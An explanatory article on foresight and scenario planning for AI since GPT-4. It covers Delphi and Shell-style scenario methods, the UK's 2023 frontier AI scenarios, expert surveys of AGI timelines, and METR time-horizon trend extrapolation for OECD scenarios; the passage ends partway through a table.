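# Foresight and scenario planning for the future of AI since GPT-4

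## What foresight is and why it was applied to AI after GPT-4

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. Military planners, oil companies and ministries had practised it for decades before many of them began applying it in earnest to artificial intelligence (AI), after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model wrote fluent prose and working computer code and did well in school examinations. Governments had to make decisions about regulation, spending and security when nobody, including the developers, could confidently predict what the next model would be able to do.

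Most of the work ends in either a forecast or a scenario. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability so that someone can later score it. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) cites a typical forecast that demand for high-quality language data, which systems like GPT-4 are trained on, would exceed supply by 2026. Anyone can check this at the end of 2026 if someone has defined "high-quality".

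A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually one of a set and usually without a probability. The same civil servants wrote one in which open-source developers, who publish their systems for others to use and alter, link several AI systems together in the late 2020s and produce agents that carry out complex tasks on their own. A few early adopters use the agents for attacks, and in 2030 intelligence services start to hear of terrorists trying to make biological weapons with them. The scenario is meant to let officials try out policies, and it can do that well or badly whether or not the events occur.

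There is also an arithmetical reason for not giving a scenario a probability. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely once the steps before it have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding more detail makes the scenario more useful to think with but lowers that probability further.

### From RAND to Shell

Scenario writing came out of American military research. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US military, wrote accounts of future wars as if people living in that future had written them. He called them scenarios, a word he borrowed from the film industry. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and extended the technique to politics and society. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* advises writers to be plausible but not to limit themselves to the most probable events, since events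 that observers would have called implausible beforehand often happen.

Other RAND staff preferred to question experts. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the Delphi method to experiments that logicians and mathematicians ran there in the early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes how organisers send experts a series of questionnaires, sharing the group's opinions between rounds, to reach the most reliable consensus they can. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) covers six panels, with 82 respondents in total, who looked up to fifty years ahead. The automation panel had to estimate, among other things, when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. A third of that panel expected automation to cause social upheaval, while the majority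 trusted counter-measures such as retraining to prevent the worst.

Gordon and Helmer were frank about what such a study could not do. It could narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present, but it could not uncover the unexpected breakthrough. Even extrapolation went astray at times: Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the experts put the world's population at 8 billion in 2100, when it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020. (She counts automatic translation among their successes.)

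In France, meanwhile, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a school he called *la prospective*. Berger began with the future a society wanted and used it to guide public policy. The two traditions had some contact, since Bertrand de Jouvenel, a leading French writer on the future, was one of Gordon and Helmer's overseas respondents. The idea that the future is partly a matter of choice also reached the American Commission on the Year 2000. Its first report, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), disclaimed prophecy and offered "alternative futures" to choose among.

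Royal Dutch/Shell made scenarios famous. From 1965 it ran a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed the oil business would keep growing as before. Pierre Wack, a French economist who built up Shell's scenario work with Edward Newland, saw a deeper problem than the quality of the forecasts. In Wack (1985), *Scenarios*, he argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and managers learn to rely on them, but they fail at the large shifts, when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

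Wack's first scenarios did not help managers either. For France, he combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the oil regime would be liberalised or unchanged, and got four futures that managers could not act on. The exercise became useful when he separated uncertainties from what he calls predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences are still to come. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream will flood within days.

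He and his colleagues examined each oil exporter. Countries with ample reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, could not usefully spend much more income, and those that could spend it lacked the reserves. So no exporter had both the means and the motive to pump as much oil as the demand forecasts required. A sharp price rise was coming, but its timing was uncertain. In September 1972 the planners showed top management a family of scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975. They also presented scenarios that assumed there would somehow be enough energy. One of these required three miracles: huge finds in every oil province at once, exporters willing to exchange oil for money they could not use, and no war or accident in a world without spare capacity. The embargo began in the autumn of 1973.

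Shell (2013) describes this as a triumph that left decision makers mentally ready for the crisis. Wack's own account is more modest. He says that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations, which disappointed him and led him to redesign them. The management magazine strategy+business describes the same difficulty at most companies that write scenarios. The Harvard Business Review (2013) adds that prediction was never really the point of Shell's method, which is fair to Wack but also makes the method hard to fault. Shell's history alone cannot settle whether scenarios work.

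The historian Jenny Andersson is more critical. Her article *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), which draws on Shell's scenario archives, treats the company's scenarios partly as tools of persuasion. Shell took the early ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and used later ones to depict a future beyond the limits on oil that OPEC and environmentalists described. The same concern applies to AI, where companies with products to sell also publish visions of the future. The UK government noted in 2023 that many experts who thought human-level AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it.

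Peter Schwartz, whom *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) names as Wack's successor at Shell, took the method to the consultancy Global Business Network, which taught it to the heads of multinational firms. Governments also adopted it. Andersson finds that scenarios were already circulating among companies, national planning commissions and the OECD, an economic organisation of rich countries, in the 1970s. Governments later set up permanent units, including the UK's Foresight programme, which dates from 1994 and is now part of the Government Office for Science, and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which opened in 2009. Much of their routine work is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. Someone scanning in 2023 would have noted AutoGPT, a program that used GPT-4 to pursue a goal step by step. It repeatedly got stuck in loops, but it showed that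 people were trying to build autonomous agents from language models.

### Which futures, and how much anyone can know about them

Foresight practitioners sort futures into four kinds. Possible futures are those that nothing known rules out, plausible futures fit current understanding of how the world works, and probable futures are likely given the evidence. Each of these groups contains the next, and textbooks often draw them as a cone that widens with distance from the present. Preferred futures depend on values, so they may lie anywhere in the cone, including its unlikely edge.

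Views about AI in 2023 fit this scheme. The UK government thought it almost certain that the leading models would become more capable over the next few years, so long as their makers could still get data, computing power, money and skilled staff. That was a probable future, and close to what Wack would have called predetermined. The government also found too little evidence to rule out an AI system that threatened human existence, though many of its experts considered one highly unlikely. Such a system was therefore possible but, in those experts' view, far from probable. Much public argument about AI is between people discussing what is possible and people discussing what is probable.

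The method also depends on the kind of future being studied. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses an older division into predictive scenarios, which describe what will happen, explorative scenarios, which describe what can happen, and normative scenarios, which describe how to reach a chosen target.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. An insurer that knows from its records that one house in 500 burns down each year can multiply the cost of a fire by 1/500 to set a premium. RAND researchers later used the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, which causes matter, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them.

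The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks, was a case of deep uncertainty in 2023. The experts the UK government consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. They also disagreed about what would count as AGI. Averaging such answers is of little use because the midpoint of 2025 and 2070 is in the late 2040s, which may not match any expert's view, and "never" cannot be averaged.

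Forecasters reasonably reply that a minister who spends £100 million guarding against a danger is acting as though it were likely and serious enough to justify the money, so declining to state a probability only hides the one being assumed. Scenario planners answer that once each scenario has a number, everyone reads only the most likely one. In 2023, the planners had the better case on the date of AGI, because the numbers mostly reflected differences in definition and theory. For narrower questions, such as how much computing power the next models would use, forecasters had measurements worth using.

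### What GPT-4 and ChatGPT changed for planners

Most earlier AI systems did one task. AlphaGo played a board game and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, so a ministry could consider each within its own field. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time at a wide variety of tasks. One such model could draft a legal document, tutor a pupil and help a fraudster, so a change in one product could disrupt plans in many departments at once.

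AI was also gaining abilities sooner than experts had expected. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, did worse than most people on calculus questions; GPT-4, released months later, scored at about the human median. The UK government reported that the pace had surprised forecasters and machine-learning researchers, although progress in some areas had fallen short of predictions. Researchers could estimate fairly well how much better a model would get at predicting the next word if they trained it with more data and computing power, but they could not predict which skills would come with that improvement. Users sometimes discovered abilities after release that the developers had not anticipated. Researchers disagreed, and still do, about whether such abilities really appear suddenly, but the answer matters little for planning because the abilities were unexpected either way.

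After OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, how people chose to use AI systems also became as important an unknown as what the systems could do. By the time the UK government wrote its report, an Office for National Statistics survey had found that 5% of British adults said they used AI a lot and 45% a little, though it was unclear what respondents counted as AI.

Academic interest rose over the same period, but GPT-4 does not fully explain the rise, which began before either GPT-4 or ChatGPT could have influenced published papers. Barnett and colleagues found 59 computing papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. There were about two a year from 2015 to 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Twenty-one of the 59 dealt mainly with AI, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

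### The UK's work before the AI Safety Summit

By autumn 2023, according to the UK government, leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the US government. For the UK's foresight work, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The results informed the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park that November. The government's discussion paper told delegates what the leading models could do and what might go wrong. Its annex, *Future risks of frontier AI*, looked ahead to 2030.

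The officials wrote in the annex that quantitative forecasts of technology are often too high or too low, and may leave out what happens when people combine several AI systems, what laws governments pass and what the public will accept. So instead of simply commissioning forecasts, they chose five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, constraints and access; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. They built five scenarios from these, using workshops and a systematic check of which combinations were consistent.

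They also chose not to organise the work around AGI. A model could be disruptive or dangerous without matching people at everything, so officials could prepare without first settling when AGI would come. Their second scenario, for example, does not depend on human-level AI. Fairly narrow systems that most users consider technically safe automate work in sectors such as accounting and transport, and the resulting unemployment sets off a public backlash.

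The officials left new government interventions out of every scenario because they wanted policymakers to supply those themselves. They also left out any largely benign future. All five scenarios are therefore uncomfortable by design, and reading them as the range of what the government expected for 2030 would give too gloomy a picture. According to the annex, a better outcome is not implausible.

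### The main methods

A set of scenarios is one of several foresight tools, and most exercises combine two or three. Some teams write a single detailed narrative, such as *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In role-play, people act as governments or companies and respond to one another's moves. Researchers built the game Intelligence Rising to role-play the development of advanced AI in this way. Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that would lead there. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, came close to this in a 2022 contest that asked entrants to describe a good world with AGI in 2045 and give dates for the events leading to it.

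Trend extrapolation measures how fast something has grown and projects that rate forward. The UK government estimated that the computing power used to train AI systems grew by a factor of 55 million over a decade. That is a doubling about every five months. The government also warned that continuing this trend past 2030 would mean spending hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run, so anyone extrapolating it has to ask who would pay.

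| Method | Question | What it yields | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | What do informed people expect, and how far do they disagree? | A spread of dates or probabilities, ideally with reasons | Dates for AGI from 2025 to never, collected by the UK government in 2023 |
| Trend extrapolation | Where will a measured quantity be if its growth continues? | A curve with a value for each year | Growth in the computing power used for training |
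| Scenario sets | Which different futures should a plan be able to cope with? | Several contrasting descriptions, usually without probabilities | The UK's five scenarios for 2030 |
| Single narratives | How might one course of events unfold, step by step? | A dated story whose causal links readers can dispute | *AI 2027* |
| Role-play | How would people with conflicting aims react to one another? | A record of moves and misjudgements to discuss afterwards | Intelligence Rising |
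| Backcasting | What must happen first if a wanted future is to come about? | A chain of steps from the target year back to the present | The Future of Life Institute's contest on 2045 |

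## Asking experts through Delphi rounds, surveys and forecasting panels

To find out what experts expect, organisers define an event, choose a panel, ask the question, often let panellists see one another's answers, and combine the results. In AI forecasting, small choices at these steps have shifted the forecast date by decades.

A forecast can't be scored unless the event it predicts is defined. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes the parts of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror. Respondents are told to judge what machines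 could do, whether or not anyone would use them to do it.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. They know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, may lack skill in forecasting or knowledge of the economics and politics that also affect it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, therefore also recruits superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some of them earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public geopolitical forecasting tournament. It will remain unclear whether skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI until someone scores their AI forecasts.

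Survey results depend partly on who answers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

### How a Delphi works, and why it is anonymous

Delphi surveys of AI experts follow RAND's method of repeated questionnaires, in which panellists see one another's answers without names. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used the method in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) to decide what AI forecasters should study. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part, and began with four open questions. The organisers merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest and sent the list back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then scored each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. With a panel this small, three dropouts can shift an average, and the way the organisers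 merge and group answers also influences the result.

Anonymity reduces the social pressure that experts would face in a meeting. When a famous professor speaks early, her junior colleagues may hesitate to contradict her, and someone who has argued for 2030 in front of the whole room may not want to be seen moving to 2045. Without names, panellists can judge a forecast only by the number and the reasoning, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

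Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated 24 risks. Many of the experts are listed as co-authors, so readers know they took part but not which answers they gave. The organisers expected the feedback to remove false disagreements as well as social pressure. For example, one expert might put the chance of a huge financial loss at 5% and another at 60% because the first is thinking of a single disaster and the second of losses added up over five years. After reading each other's reasons, they can agree on what the question means, and any remaining gap is a real difference of opinion.

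If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from each of 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%. These figures are less alarming than they look because "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expensive cyberattack could qualify with far fewer deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below 10%.

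### Reading the median and the spread

Organisers like the median, the middle answer when all answers are ranked, because a few extreme replies barely affect it. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The mean is higher because a sizeable minority gave large numbers. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

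Experts' estimates can be widely spread because every expert is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of something different. Organisers can tell these apart only if they ask each person for a range. A confidence interval instead shows how precisely the panel's average is known. Saeri and colleagues report one of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but individual experts' estimates may be far outside it. Grace and colleagues caution that the band around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because many more people answered, not because respondents agreed more.

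### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points, for instance a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 70. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, which gives that person's probability for every year, and then average the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which the average probability, F(t), reaches 50%. If three people put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2040. If the most doubtful person says 1% instead, the average falls to 47% and the date moves later, even though the middle estimate is still 50%. Because a gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, the method also cannot represent the view that the event may never happen.

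The surveys describe the same goal in two ways. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task, while others estimate when "full automation of labour" will be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
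| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The order of questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that thinking of one job that is hard to automate leads respondents to give a later date.

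In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, which is that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both survey questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", which rules this out unless some respondents ignored the instruction.

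Respondents also gave different dates depending on the question's wording. The organisers asked some for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years, such as 20. A consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve either way. In 2023, those who named a year put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, so the wording alone accounted for the difference between 2040 and 2057. AI Impacts combines the two groups' answers.

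How a question is asked can have an enormous effect on estimates of very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical post on an online forum, cites a comparison in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when they answered with odds of one in some number and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

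Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, because the wording stays much the same. The 13-year move to an earlier date between 2022 and 2023 is hard to dismiss as a result of AI Impacts widening its invitations from two publication venues to six, because researchers from the new venues held similar views to the rest. But in the newer surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower milestones they had already dated in 2016. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence from a survey in 2012 and 2013. That survey used a different panel and definition, but the most recent date is hardly earlier.

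The most recent survey has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to build its invitation list. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026.

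### The tournament of 2022 and its score

Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, included questions with much nearer dates. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They worked through four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that specialists and superforecasters, working in teams for prize money, would converge on good estimates. They did not converge in most categories of risk, though exchanging reasons clarified their disagreement.

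By the time of the Institute's first scoring, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
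| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The olympiad forecasts were not unusual at the time. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post recording a public bet on the same subject, gives an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025. An event with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so a single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The forecasts erred in the same direction on all four results, but these were not four independent mistakes, because someone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. Participants also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

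The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be, and machines to capture many times more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one who is better than five in six, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage here because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, but a panel that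 departs from a trend should still be able to explain why.

The Institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on distant risks to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy and those views. So far, then, a good record on questions about 2024 is little help in judging who is right about extinction by 2100.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

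Since June 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that answers new questions every month and some old ones again. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For the survey of April and May 2026, the Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

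The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the median answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because group medians do not multiply exactly.

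Strictly, the panellists were predicting whether more than half of them would one day agree that AGI existed. This lets the Institute settle a matter that nobody can measure directly, but such answers are easy to misreport. An expert who expects 30% of her colleagues to choose "rapid progress" may herself think it almost impossible. The Institute made this kind of mistake with an earlier question in its launch report, and revised both the report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics noticed. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* covers the problem in detail.

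The panel has sometimes underestimated near-term progress. At the end of 2025, it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% only by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The problem set changes over time, so later scores may be lower, but the Institute says the question will still resolve at 33% or more. A commenter on the post adds that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best models before it had solved one each.

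Five problems are limited evidence on their own, but a second measure supports the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

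Not every group's forecasts have lagged behind AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so this group was more bullish than most. It was also forecasting only about a year ahead.

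### What counts as AGI

The dates are late partly because the event is so demanding. Under the Institute's definition, a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it were still worse than good film editors. It would also have to be on sale at an acceptable price, and most of the panel would have to be convinced.

Answers are very different under a looser definition of AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is small and is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.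 But because the definitions differ, the same person could consistently tell Cybernews that AGI already exists and tell the Forecasting Research Institute that it will arrive in 2050.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. High-level machine intelligence covers physical work as well as desk work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the Institute's definition of AGI lets them cost five times as much. High-level machine intelligence is the stricter target in those respects, yet AI Impacts' respondents expected it in 2042, earlier than the Institute's experts expected AGI. A strict definition of AGI also can't explain why a forecast was too low on a programming test, which was measured by a score. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

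Organisers have tried several ways around the problem. In the 2022 tournament they made one person the judge, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Others choose a narrower event. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a model to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition doesn't cover other work, such as surgery or sales, but it concerns a choice that one company could actually face.

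Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute, has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, each defined by capabilities that a system must demonstrate. Its forecasts have moved further than those of the researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected arrival of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025, even for the version that requires robotics. (Language models drafted most of their review, and human researchers checked it.) Since anyone can join or leave the site, some of that movement may come from a change in who is forecasting.

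### Why capability and economic forecasts can differ

A forecast of AI's capabilities is of little use for predicting its economic effects without estimates of how quickly people will use it and what will hold them back. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about these separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance.

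Yet the median respondent in every group, including staff at AI companies, expected the American economy to grow by just 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts. The two beliefs are compatible, because a hospital, for example, might be able to buy software that reads scans as well as a radiologist but still need regulatory approval, insurance and retrained staff before it treated more patients. The economists mentioned such delays, along with an ageing population, possible infrastructure shortages and the slow spread of earlier technologies.

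The scenarios probably made respondents look somewhat more confident about capability than they were. Even the "slow" progress scenario included robots able to unload dishwashers in some homes, so respondents who expected less still had to choose it. In discussion of a similar scenario in the Institute's own panel, one critic pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a general household robot until mid-2032.

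Even in a scenario of rapid progress, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5%. Their estimates also varied much more in that scenario. Karger and colleagues calculated that the economists disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

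## Extending measured trends into scenarios

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than someone who simply extended past trends. But extending a trend requires a quantity that researchers have measured in the same way for years, and few AI benchmarks last that long before models reach the top score. METR's task time horizon has no top score, because there is always a longer task to try. An OECD working paper of February 2026 varies this trend in four ways to help produce four scenarios for 2030.

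### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system spends on it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR keeps up to date, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a human two hours, and is usually several times faster than a human when it does.

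METR first hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the n successful attempts, multiplying them together and taking the nth root. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes.

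*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, notes that people failed tasks by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. Leaving out these failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its task times are more likely to be too long, because a hired specialist lacks the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

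METR then runs the AI system on every task, several times each, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/k). METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes. With k at about 0.83, its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of five.

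A model may consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From single horizons to a trend

If the horizon grows exponentially, plotting its logarithm against each model's release date gives a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and applied it to models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. That 1,500-fold increase is between ten and eleven doublings, or about one every seven months.

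The doubling time depends on which years and tasks go into it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old results for the earliest models. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper. METR measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

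Task difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range after GPT-4, so some of the fast growth in their time horizons since then probably overstates how much they improved.

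METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity. METR has seen no slowdown, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Because a good fit so far cannot show whether a plateau is coming, there is good reason to draw more than one curve.

### Four scenarios from one curve

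*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), uses trend extrapolation to make its four scenarios concrete and consistent. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists, and they did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They had first considered 2035, but experts questioned that date and wanted information about 2030 because AI could advance extremely fast, according to an OECD meeting summary (2025).

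For software, the projection starts from a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Its evidence ends in October 2025, 56 months before June 2030.

| Scenario | Rule for the software horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double the starting value | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft speed |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery |
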